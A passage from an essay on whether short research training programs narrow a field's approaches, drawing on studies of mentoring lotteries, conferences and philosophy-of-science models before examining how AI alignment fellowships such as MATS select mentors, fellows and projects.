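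Experiments can also show researchers that they are wrong. Delbrück, who had not believed in lysogeny, accepted it within about a year of Lwoff's experiments. Judges mostly lack this kind of correction, because no experiment can show that a sentence was too long, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeals court decisions. Preferences acquired in a short course may therefore last longer among judges than among researchers, though they could also last a long time in a field whose experiments are slow or inconclusive.

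### A lottery for young economists

Economists have used a lottery to test a short program in their own profession. CeMENT, run by a committee of the American Economic Association, is a two-day mentoring workshop for female assistant professors of economics. Participants work in small groups with senior economists from their research area, who comment on their papers and advise them on publishing, grants and tenure. More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organizers chose participants at random and followed both those they admitted and those they turned away.

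*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie, Croson and colleagues, 2010) reported the first results. Five years after the 2004 workshop, the women who had won a place averaged three more publications and 0.4 more grants from two large federal funders than those who had lost the draw. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie, Blau and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to the 2004 to 2014 cohorts. The women who had won a place were more likely to have stayed in academia, and more likely to have tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked institutions in economics.

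These are large effects for two days, and the lottery makes selection an unlikely explanation. The workshop probably worked through practical advice, encouragement and contacts, since it can hardly have taught much economics to people who already had doctorates. A short program can therefore affect a field by changing who stays in it, even if nobody's taste changes. If a program offers this help only to people with one approach, the field may shift toward that approach over the years as people with other approaches leave.

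### Whether meetings create collaborations

Ties between researchers are easier to measure than taste, because scientists name their collaborators on papers and grant applications. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized experiment on such ties at Harvard Medical School. Researchers interested in a new biomedical grant shared information about their work in 90-minute sessions, and the experimenters randomly chose who attended each session together.

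Two people who had been in the same 90-minute session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The chance for any given pair was still tiny, rising from 0.16% to 0.28%, or about one extra joint application for every 830 pairs. But a room of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so one evening could be expected to produce roughly one new application. The effect is more impressive because these researchers worked close to one another and could have got in touch at any time.

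A larger test came in 2012, when the American Political Science Association canceled its annual meeting in New Orleans at very short notice because of Hurricane Isaac. The program was already settled, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify people who would have attended. They estimate that the cancellation made a participant 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. The storm kept people away regardless of how keen they were to attend, so differences in keenness can't explain the drop.

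This result partly supports the skeptics, who suspect that alumni of a program would have found each other anyway. A 16% drop means about five in six expected collaborations did not depend on the meeting. Political scientists have other conferences, and some participants presumably knew each other already. The share that depends on a meeting may be higher in a very new field, where newcomers have fewer other places to meet, but the study can't show that.

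### A week at a Gordon conference

*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied Gordon Research Conferences, a kind of meeting closer to a short course. Each conference usually brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week. They live in dormitories, attend a single series of talks and have informal activities in the afternoons. Applicants submit an abstract, and a committee of scientists decides whom to admit. Chai and Freeman took the attendance lists of 15 biology conferences from 1992 to 1995, which named 1,254 people, and tracked their publications for five years before and after.

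The researchers had wanted to compare the attendees with applicants who were accepted but did not come, but the conferences' privacy concerns made this impossible. Instead, they matched each attendee with one or two biologists who had published on the same topics and had similar experience, output and citations.

Matching can't show who was actively looking for collaborators, so Chai and Freeman also predicted each person's attendance from career stage, distance to the site and similarity to the typical attendee, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. The idea is that someone who goes because the site is nearby isn't going out of a special eagerness to collaborate.

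Collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4% among people who had never written a paper with anyone else at the conference, and by 19.5% among people who had. These percentages apply to the number of joint papers plus one, a common way of handling zeros, so for someone who would otherwise have written none, a 9.4% rise is about a tenth of a paper a year. Attendees' total number of collaborations barely changed, so the conferences seem to have affected whom they worked with more than how much they collaborated.

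This is weaker evidence than the Harvard experiment. Career stage and distance can affect collaboration directly, which would invalidate the prediction step. Chai and Freeman suggest, for example, that people who live near the site may help organize the conference and so meet more of the participants. The estimates also vary widely with the method. Without the prediction step, the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties is 10.5 times instead of 9.4%. When Chai and Freeman analyzed both groups of attendees together, they found no clear increase in collaboration. The direction of the effect is believable, given the Harvard and hurricane results, but its size is very uncertain.

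### New partners in the same subject

The Gordon conferences don't fit well with the simplest version of the narrowing view, in which people who train together form a clique and talk mostly to each other. Among attendees with no earlier ties to other attendees, the average number of joint papers with them rose from zero to about 0.2. Pairs of attendees who wrote together also generally worked farther apart than pairs made up of an attendee and a matched biologist, so the conferences did more than give colleagues from one campus a week together. Attendees with at most ten years' experience were 64% more likely than more senior attendees to form new collaborations, probably because fewer people knew their work beforehand.

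Scientists' daily contacts often come from a single laboratory or department. The physicists Kaiser studied drew Feynman diagrams the way their local teachers did. A meeting that connects such groups can expose their members to other habits, as Élie Wollman's move from Paris to Pasadena did for the phage group. A program that draws people from many places may therefore widen their views more than staying at home would.

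But meetings also strengthen old cliques. At the Gordon conferences, the people who had collaborated most with other attendees beforehand also formed the most collaborations afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in earlier ties was associated with more than twice as many later collaborations. The conference may not have caused all of this, since people who already work together presumably have other reasons to continue.

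The new partners also tended to share a subject. Each Gordon conference has one theme, and the organizers choose the participants to suit it. In the Harvard experiment, which mixed specialties, the sessions had a larger effect on pairs from the same specialty. A short program can therefore introduce people to collaborators outside their local circle who still share their approach. Whether it connects different approaches probably depends on whom the organizers invite, and even then people may choose partners whose work resembles their own.

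### What people work on years later

Hardly any of this evidence covers what people choose to work on years later, which is the outcome that matters most for narrowing. Courts choose the judges' topics for them. The CeMENT trial measured publications, grants and jobs. The Harvard result concerns applications for one grant, and the hurricane study counted joint papers but did not measure whether they took their authors in a new direction.

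Chai and Freeman came closest. They defined each conference's core as the most common subject keywords in the attendees' earlier papers, then counted how many of those keywords appeared in each attendee's later papers. People who had cited other attendees before the conference stayed closer to the core afterward, as did people whose profiles were already typical. This shows that people near the center of a subject tend to remain there, but the analysis compares attendees only with each other, so they might have remained there without a conference.

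Their interviews with 18 life scientists at least show that a meeting can redirect someone's work. The evidence here is a single recollection by a molecular biologist in Britain, whose group had no confidence in a theory until a speaker from Harvard talked about something "utterly different". After that, a few experiments seemed worth doing.

Blind spots are harder still to measure, because they consist of work that people didn't do. Counting the phage students' papers on the T phages would not have revealed the experiments on lysogeny that they never tried. Detecting such a gap requires knowing what similar people without the training went on to study.

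A program with more good applicants than places could test how it affects their later research. It would ask all applicants what they wanted to work on, choose by lottery among those it could not easily rank, and classify everyone's research five and ten years later. If the lottery winners ended up working on a smaller range of topics than the losers, the program had narrowed their research. If the winners covered the same range but more of them were still doing research, the program had helped to build the field without narrowing it.

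## When a shared research taste costs a field

Even if a lottery showed that a program narrows its participants' research, that narrowing might not harm the field. When a field has one good method and several poor ones, most people should probably use the good one. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models to work out when such agreement does harm. The models are crude, and one of the best known contained programming errors, but they help identify which facts about a field matter.

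### Ten chemists and one molecule

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Because the chemists are thoroughly rational, they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

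Some invented numbers illustrate what went wrong. Suppose ten chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure. If *n* of them use X-rays, they succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^*n*). If *n* of them build models, the probability is 0.3(1 − 0.7^*n*). The chance of success with X-rays therefore stays below 60% however many chemists use them, perhaps because the molecule may not form good crystals. Each additional chemist closes 30% of the remaining gap to 60%, so one chemist has an 18% chance, two have 31% and ten have 58%.

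Suppose also that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. If *a* chemists use X-rays and *b* build models, the chance that at least one approach works is

1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.7^*a*)] × [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.7^*b*)]

| X-ray chemists | Model-builders | Chance of finding the structure | Expected credit per X-ray chemist | Expected credit per model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 5.8% | – |
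| 9 | 1 | 61.4% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 63.2% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 63.9% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 63.7% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The field is most likely to succeed with seven people working on X-rays and three building models. A tenth X-ray chemist raises the chance of success by less than 1 percentage point, but would raise it by almost 4 points as the first model-builder.

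The chemists in this example are right that X-rays are twice as promising, but they ignore how many other people are already using them. A shared research taste can have the same effect. If all ten learned as students that model-building is mere guesswork, each will have a respectable reason to use X-rays, and all ten will do so.

That taste lowers the chance of success by only about 6 points if the chemists have ranked the approaches correctly. In a new field they may not have. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they have the two the wrong way round. The chance of success is then 51% with all ten on X-rays and 62% with the split of seven and three, so the loss nearly doubles to 11 points.

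To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods could work, and he reports similar conclusions without that assumption. With the numbers above, his assumption would favor a slightly more even split, of six and four.

Kitcher also considers the reply that scientists can believe one theory and work on another, so a chemist could think X-rays more promising and still build models. He answers that someone who only wants to reach the truth personally has no reason to do this, because working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. The choice makes sense only for someone who considers what colleagues are doing and wants the whole field to succeed.

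Kitcher's historical examples are scientists who may have been unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people did this. That is easier to say about du Toit, who turned out to be right, than about Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had given it up. But Kitcher thinks it was not a bad thing that Priestley tried everything he could to save the theory.

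### What competition for credit can fix

A field may not need unreasonable people if its members are ambitious. Suppose that when an approach succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning a prize. A chemist's expected credit is then the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. The last two columns of the table show this.

If all ten chemists work on X-rays, each can expect 5.8% of a prize. The first to switch to models can expect 9%, so someone will switch. A second chemist also gains by switching, from 6.4% to 7.7%. A third would drop from 7.1% to 6.6%, so no one else switches. That leaves eight chemists on X-rays and two on models, which gives the field a 63.2% chance of success. They get most of the benefit of the ideal split, although none of them was trying to help the field.

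A shared taste can keep researchers from leaving X-ray work for model-building. Reviewers who regard model-building as guesswork may deny its users credit even when it works, and teachers who share that view won't teach it.

Competition also does little to draw people to approaches that are unlikely to succeed. If model-building had at most a 15% chance of success instead of 30%, the field would still do best with two people on it, but a lone model-builder could expect only 4.5% of a prize, so nobody would leave X-rays to try it.

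Kitcher describes a related problem with approaches that achieve very little until several people work on them. No one wants to be the first to leave the popular alternative, so everyone may stay there. The remedy is for several people to switch together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the graduate students follow. A short program can also get people to switch together. Conway's MIT students learned her design method as a group, so none of them had to take it up alone. A program that gives all its students the same taste can therefore make the field more varied, if that taste is unusual there.

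### Dropping the better option too soon

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each approach is. In practice, scientists have to find this out, partly from one another's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He starts with four medical researchers who have an established treatment and a new one that may be better or worse.

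The four researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each tests the treatment that seems better to them, so only the two who put the chance above 50% test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both get discouraging results by chance. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

When all four researchers learn of both results, they multiply their odds by 0.4/0.6 once for each result. Their estimates drop to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so all four now prefer the old treatment. Work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and run another experiment.

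Zollman then simulated communities of various sizes. Each researcher starts with a random opinion, tests the treatment that currently seems better, and updates on the results of all their contacts. In a "complete" network, everyone sees all the results. In a "cycle", researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results. In 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle found the better treatment more often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded.

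Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with fewer connections were generally more reliable, because a run of bad luck with the better treatment discouraged only the few researchers who heard of it. The others kept using that treatment long enough for more accurate results to come in.

A short program adds connections between researchers. They hear about each other's failures over dinner instead of reading about them a year later, and a dozen of them may give up on the same idea in the same week. If Zollman's model applied to every field, this would be a serious argument against bringing researchers together.

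Philosophers often cite research on stomach ulcers as a real case. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from over 1,000 patients. The bacterium that causes most ulcers shows up poorly with the stain he used. For more than twenty years afterward, most researchers concentrated on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually established the bacterium's role and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. As in the model, one widely read study may have put nearly everybody off the better hypothesis, though it is hard to know how many people would have pursued it without Palmer's study.

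### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's result holds for a much narrower range of problems than he thought. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran his simulations with many settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each simulated researcher tries a treatment 1,000 times per round. The typical random error in 1,000 trials is about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference between the treatments.

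When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, the cycle's advantage in a group of ten fell below 2 percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting contact, because they collected so much data that bad luck averaged out. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for the cycle. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20, and few fields would wait that long to gain less than one percentage point.

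Limited contact therefore helps only when a field has few researchers, collects little data at a time and is choosing between options that are hard to tell apart. A new field can easily meet all three conditions, so the result may be relevant to short programs. However, Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can confidently say which real communities resemble which model.

They also point out that it would be odd to withhold data from people precisely when data are scarce. A better way for a field to avoid the trap is to have some members keep testing both options, or to have everyone agree beforehand on how much evidence they need before dropping one. This conclusion is more useful than Zollman's original one because it means a program can introduce all its participants to one another and show them all the results without doing harm, so long as some of them keep working on the option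 that looks worse.

Such a field needs what philosophers call "transient diversity", a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for a fair test and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions, from individual stubbornness to sparse networks, work by prolonging this variety. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a field from agreeing promptly on a theory that works.

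In a recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is. People facing an easy problem will probably solve it whatever their colleagues do. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups of volunteers searched for good solutions to a puzzle. Restricting what they could learn from one another sometimes improved the group's performance, because they tried a wider variety of solutions. These experiments give some support to the idea that diversity helps a group find better solutions, but a puzzle that volunteers can finish in a laboratory session is very different from the problems a research field works on.

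### Followers, mavericks and a programming error

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, scientists choose between two options. Most fields have many more, and researchers have to discover what they are. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, model this as exploring an unknown landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one way of studying a topic, with its own question, instruments, methods and background theory. The height of a square represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, except for two hills.

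Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist, all of whom start on the flat and can see only their immediate surroundings:

- Controls ignore everyone else and try to walk uphill.
- Followers look at the eight neighboring squares and prefer the best one that somebody has already visited.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

A community of followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model resembles a field with a strong shared taste, and it performed very poorly. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited an average of 17% of the squares on the hills, while 400 mavericks visited 90% in 200 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the community's coverage to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers by leading them to better areas, and that a good field probably needs a few mavericks among many followers.

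Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) were suspicious of how badly the controls performed, so in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* they compared the controls with two very simple kinds of scientist. Random walkers wander until they happen on a hill, then climb it. Straight walkers never change direction, even on a hill.

| Ten scientists of one kind | Runs in which they found both peaks | Average rounds needed, when they did |
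|---|---|---|
| Controls (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 95% | 6,075 |
| Followers (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 0% | – |
| Mavericks (Weisberg and Muldoon) | 99% | 80 |
| Random walkers (Alexander and colleagues) | 99% | 249 |
| Straight walkers (Alexander and colleagues) | Nearly 100% | 1,855 |

Scientists who wander at random should not find a hill 24 times faster than scientists who are trying to find one. Alexander and colleagues read the original program and found that the controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The followers had a worse problem, because the program moved them to a visited square if it was as high as their own, when it should have moved them only if it was higher. A follower on flat ground would take one step and then step back, because it had itself visited the square behind it. Most followers spent the entire simulation going back and forth between two squares.

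Alexander and colleagues corrected the error and counted the two groups' discoveries separately. A hundred followers now explored 23% of the hills on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The community as a whole explored more only because the mavericks made their own discoveries, not because they stimulated the followers.

The errors did not affect the mavericks, who still search this landscape well. But Alexander and colleagues also simulated scientists who all follow a rule borrowed from models of bird flocks. They move in roughly the same direction as their neighbors but turn away from anyone who comes too close. In groups of more than about 30, these scientists found the peaks more successfully than mavericks did. People with the same taste can therefore work on different things if that taste includes an aversion to doing what a colleague is already doing. So even strong evidence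 that a program gives its participants the same taste wouldn't show that it narrows the range of topics they study.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, raises a different objection, that Weisberg and Muldoon's results are a poor argument for a mixture because they imply a field would do best with mavericks alone. She attributes that implication to implausible modeling choices. In her own landscape model, a mixture of explorers and people who follow up their discoveries helps, as long as scientists can change projects fairly freely and know something about work unlike their own.

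The value of learning from others also depends on the shape of the landscape. On landscapes with many small peaks, Alexander and colleagues found that it helps only in particular circumstances, which researchers may have no way of recognizing. Pöyhönen (2017) extends the landscape model in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* and finds that diversity and social learning help only when the problem is difficult enough. He and Rosenstock's group used quite different models, so their agreement on this point is better evidence than either result alone.

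### Whether close-knit communities are more often wrong

We can't learn from any of these models how much a shared taste harms a real field, but one large study of biomedical research offers some evidence. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They checked these claims against the results of a large program of automated experiments that had measured the effects of many drugs on many genes.

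Repeated findings were more trustworthy. Claims that had appeared in only one paper agreed with the automated experiments 19% more often than chance would predict, while claims supported by several papers agreed 45.5% more often, with a plausible range of 22% to 74%.

The researchers then looked at 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims studied in papers that shared many authors and used similar methods were less likely to hold up than claims studied by separate teams using a variety of methods. If five papers come from overlapping groups of authors who all use one technique, a flaw in the technique can affect all five, and a reader who counts them as five independent confirmations will be too confident.

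This is a correlation, and close-knit communities may also study genes or drugs that are harder to measure. A mismatch with the automated experiments doesn't always mean the original claim was wrong, since a drug can affect different cells differently. The study concerns whether individual findings are true, but a field can get all its findings right while working on the wrong approach.

Shared materials made the phage workers' results comparable, but their agreement was most informative when they used different methods, as Cohen and Adams did. If both men had used the same chemical test, they might have agreed because of an error in the test.

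### When convergence pays

Converging on one approach makes sense when each additional person helps as much as the one before. Suppose every X-ray chemist added 6 percentage points to the chance of success and every model-builder added 3. Ten people on X-rays would have a 60% chance. With seven on X-rays and three building models, the chance that at least one approach succeeded would be only 47%. Research can be like this when it needs an expensive instrument or a long series of measurements that no small group could finish. Splitting such work among several approaches may leave every group too small to succeed. But once additional people on the popular approach mostly repeat each other's work, the next newcomer will usually do more good elsewhere.

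Splitting also helps only if the approaches can fail for different reasons. Suppose X-ray chemists and model-builders all depend on measurements from one sample of the molecule, and there is a 40% chance that the sample is contaminated, in which case both approaches fail. With a pure sample, the chance of success has a ceiling of 100% for X-rays and 50% for models. Each approach on its own has the same chance of success as before, but the split of seven and three now gives 57%, slightly less than the 58% from putting everyone on X-rays. In this case, the field needs somebody with a new sample.

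A field can therefore seem varied even if its dozen research agendas, with different names and leaders, all depend on one doubtful assumption. The phage group's laboratories studied many questions, but they all worked on viruses that kill their hosts, so none was likely to come across lysogeny.

Agreement on a wrong approach does little damage if people discover the mistake quickly. Suppose all ten chemists try X-rays first and switch to models if X-rays fail. Their overall chance of success is about 70%, better than any split in the table, because all ten can work on both approaches. This plan works well if the X-ray work takes a year to succeed or fail. But if it takes thirty years, most of the chemists will have retired before anyone builds a model, and a field with a deadline may never get to the second approach. When feedback is slow or ambiguous, supporters of the popular approach can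 also keep explaining away its failures.

The plan also assumes that ten X-ray chemists can become model-builders. They may lack the skill, or be unable to get a grant or a job in model-building while their reputations rest on X-rays. The longer a field has agreed on one approach, the more of its people are likely to be in this position. A short program can help, since the phage course taught working scientists new techniques in three weeks. But that was possible only because Delbrück and a few others already used those techniques every day. If everyone in a field has given up an approach, there may be nobody left to teach it.

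## How alignment fellowships choose mentors, fellows and projects

Alignment fellowships influence which approaches gain people, first by choosing mentors and then by choosing fellows and projects. Of the large alignment fellowships, MATS has described these choices in the most detail.

### Three cohorts a year

Until 2026, MATS ran a summer and a winter cohort. As part of a move to three fellowships a year, it started its first autumn cohort in September 2026, a 10-week program that ended on December 4. MATS also added a track (its name for a broad research area) for biosecurity and another for people who want to found organizations or run programs. The other five tracks cover experiments on AI models, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and the security of computer systems. The next two cohorts start on January 19 and June 1, 2027, and last about 12 weeks each.

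Fellows in the winter 2027 MATS cohort will receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn. MATS also covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives those in technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing. Most fellows probably don't come for the stipend. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of the alumni who replied said they would have come without one.

MATS trained more people in about four years than the phage course did in 26 years. It has also added mentors faster than fellows. The summer 2022 cohort had more than four fellows per mentor, while the summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Many of those mentors share a stream, so they offer far fewer than 100 different agendas.

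For most fellows, the program lasts much longer than 12 weeks. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and according to MATS, 75 of the 98 researchers in the summer 2025 cohort continued into one. In January 2026 MATS estimated that fellows spend about 60% of their total program time in extensions. MATS decides on extensions partly by double-blind review of a fellow's research plan and poster, and partly by the mentor's endorsement. The need for an endorsement gives fellows some reason to stay close to their mentor's agenda.

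### Fellowships at the AI companies

Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The projects have to fit the company's research priorities, which include control, interpretability, security and the welfare of AI models. Nearly all the work is empirical.

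A 2026 job description for Anthropic's fellowship lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, and over 35% of past fellows have since joined it. That proportion is high, but the fellowship may not have persuaded many of them to join, since Anthropic selects for people who already want to work there.

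In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, scheduled to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They do not get access to the company's internal systems.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
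|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | 10 to 12 weeks | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months, for about three quarters of fellows | Possible | None announced |
| Size | 120 in summer 2026 | Over 200 since early 2025 | Not announced |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | Monthly, amount not in the announcement |
| Who proposes projects | Varies by stream | Mentors | Not announced |

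The three programs overlap a good deal. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and has desks for both companies' fellows. Researchers at both companies also mentor MATS streams. So if all three programs favor the same approach, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than three independent judgments would be.

### The chain of trust

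MATS staff do not claim to be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they leave most decisions to people who know the work better. Advisors rate prospective mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust" and keeps some oversight of every step.

For MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for 80. To get advice on which mentors to choose, staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and recruited the 12 who were available. The advisors came from AI companies' safety teams, nonprofit research groups, policy think tanks and AI safety funders.

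MATS's advisors mostly rated applicants whose research they knew something about. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors, and all but one late applicant got at least three. MATS generally accepted applicants whose ratings averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors might share biases. In neglected areas, staff paid extra attention to specialists' ratings.

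The applicants who average between 5 and 7 matter because a cut-off on average ratings favors agendas that nobody dislikes. Suppose four advisors give one applicant 7, 7, 7 and 8, averaging 7.25. Another applicant has an unusual agenda and gets 10, 9, 4 and 3, averaging 6.5. Two advisors rated the second applicant higher than anyone rated the first, but only the first averages above 7. MATS can still take the second applicant, but it has to choose to do so deliberately.

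Like the chemists in Kitcher's example, advisors may judge an agenda's promise correctly but ignore how many people are already working on it. MATS can correct for this when it picks from the middle group and when it decides how many fellows each mentor gets. In the 2024–25 round, it accepted a smaller share of the applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control.

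MATS at first kept all its advisors' names private, as in anonymous peer review, so that the advisors could be frank about colleagues. One reader objected that general statistics about the advisors, such as how many worked at AI companies, gave outsiders almost nothing to check. MATS later published some of the names. The published list shows that those advisors and some new ones also helped choose mentors for summer 2025, so a few people's judgment can affect several cohorts in a row.

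### From 2,200 applicants to 120 fellows

Mentors used to review the applications to their own streams, but in summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally first. The fullest account of the new process is an unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026, made up of 31 short studies meant to help plan the autumn selection. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the rest against written criteria. About 600 applicants (27%) advanced and applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to about 120 people, or about 5% of applicants, and put about 63 more on a waiting list.

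For the empirical track, the grades produced a single score. One of the studies, MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the grade for technical execution comes from machine learning engineering, 30% from other software engineering and 20% from mathematics. Relevance is 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matches the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

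Suppose an applicant gets 0.8 for research skills and 0.7 for each of the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a direct background, the score is 0.40 + 0.245 + 0.105, or 0.75. With a distant background, the first term falls to 0.24 and the score to 0.59. An applicant with a direct background and the same other ratings would score 0.59 with research skills of 0.48. Perfect research skills would raise the distant applicant's score only to 0.65.

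Some discount for a distant background is reasonable in a 12-week program, because a fellow who is new to the subject will spend part of that time catching up. But outsiders sometimes bring what a field is missing, as Lwoff did for phage research, and a score like this would have counted his background in protozoa against him. The discount also depends on which mentors the program has already chosen. If MATS has no mentor for an approach, applicants trained in it are more likely to lose points.

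The study checked the discounts against the streams' choices. Of 480 applicants who had reached the final stage, 65 were on at least one stream's list, and no other set of discounts it tested predicted who was listed much better than the existing set. This shows that the discounts fit the mentors' preferences, but not that those preferences are right. The study did not test values above 0.70 for distant backgrounds, and it provided little evidence about applicants whom the score had already eliminated.

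Other results suggest that the score misses some good applicants. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams ranked five of the 14 people who advanced because of their coding test results, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the regular way. Different kinds of stream also wanted different people, so a single score is a compromise between their preferences. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematical skill was the best predictor of whether interpretability streams ranked an applicant, while control and oversight streams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

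### Testing for taste

MATS has long regarded research taste as one of the three main things it selects for and develops, along with depth and breadth of knowledge. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS explained that its definition of taste also includes judging when to give up on a line of research. Fellows in that cohort estimated their own taste had improved by 1.35 points out of 10. Their estimates may be accurate, but people who have just spent months learning to judge research are likely to feel they have improved.

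In summer 2026 many empirical streams also had applicants take a test of taste. Applicants read about a made-up research direction involving nanobots and evaluated it. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results for the 393 people who took the test:

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share that at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
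| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

Mentors clearly preferred people who did well on the test. But they presumably saw the results before they made their lists, so the table may mostly show that they used the test. The applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged about 64, almost exactly the same as the top group. If nobody had caught them, the test would have been useless for judging them.

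The test scores had almost no correlation with the main score (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the test is not just another measure of research experience and technical skill. It may measure taste, or something else, such as skill at writing short critiques. Markers also need a standard for what counts as a good answer. If they use the judgment of established alignment researchers, the test will favor people who already think like those researchers.

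The test has since become more important. For winter 2027, MATS had applicants to the empirical track take central assessments of taste, technical skill or both before they could apply to any stream. The technical assessment involves three to five hours of coding. Mentors then ranked applicants, applicants ranked streams, and MATS matched them using both sets of rankings.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

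A better test of the selection process is how well fellows do once they arrive. Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the three cohorts before summer 2026, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the analysis appeared in May.

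Information from the applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in the first of these cohorts, 34% in the second and 26% in the third. Each figure overstates how well the applications predicted ratings, because it comes from fewer than 70 people. With 57 fellows, as in the first cohort, five irrelevant facts about each applicant would account for about 9% of the variation by chance, on average. The applications accounted for more in the later cohorts, perhaps because MATS had added central grades for things like research independence and publication record.

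In three cohorts, the coding test predicted fairly well who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated them. This is partly to be expected, because MATS rated only the people it admitted. If nearly all of them could program well enough, the remaining differences may not have mattered much, though someone who could not program at all might still have struggled. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight.

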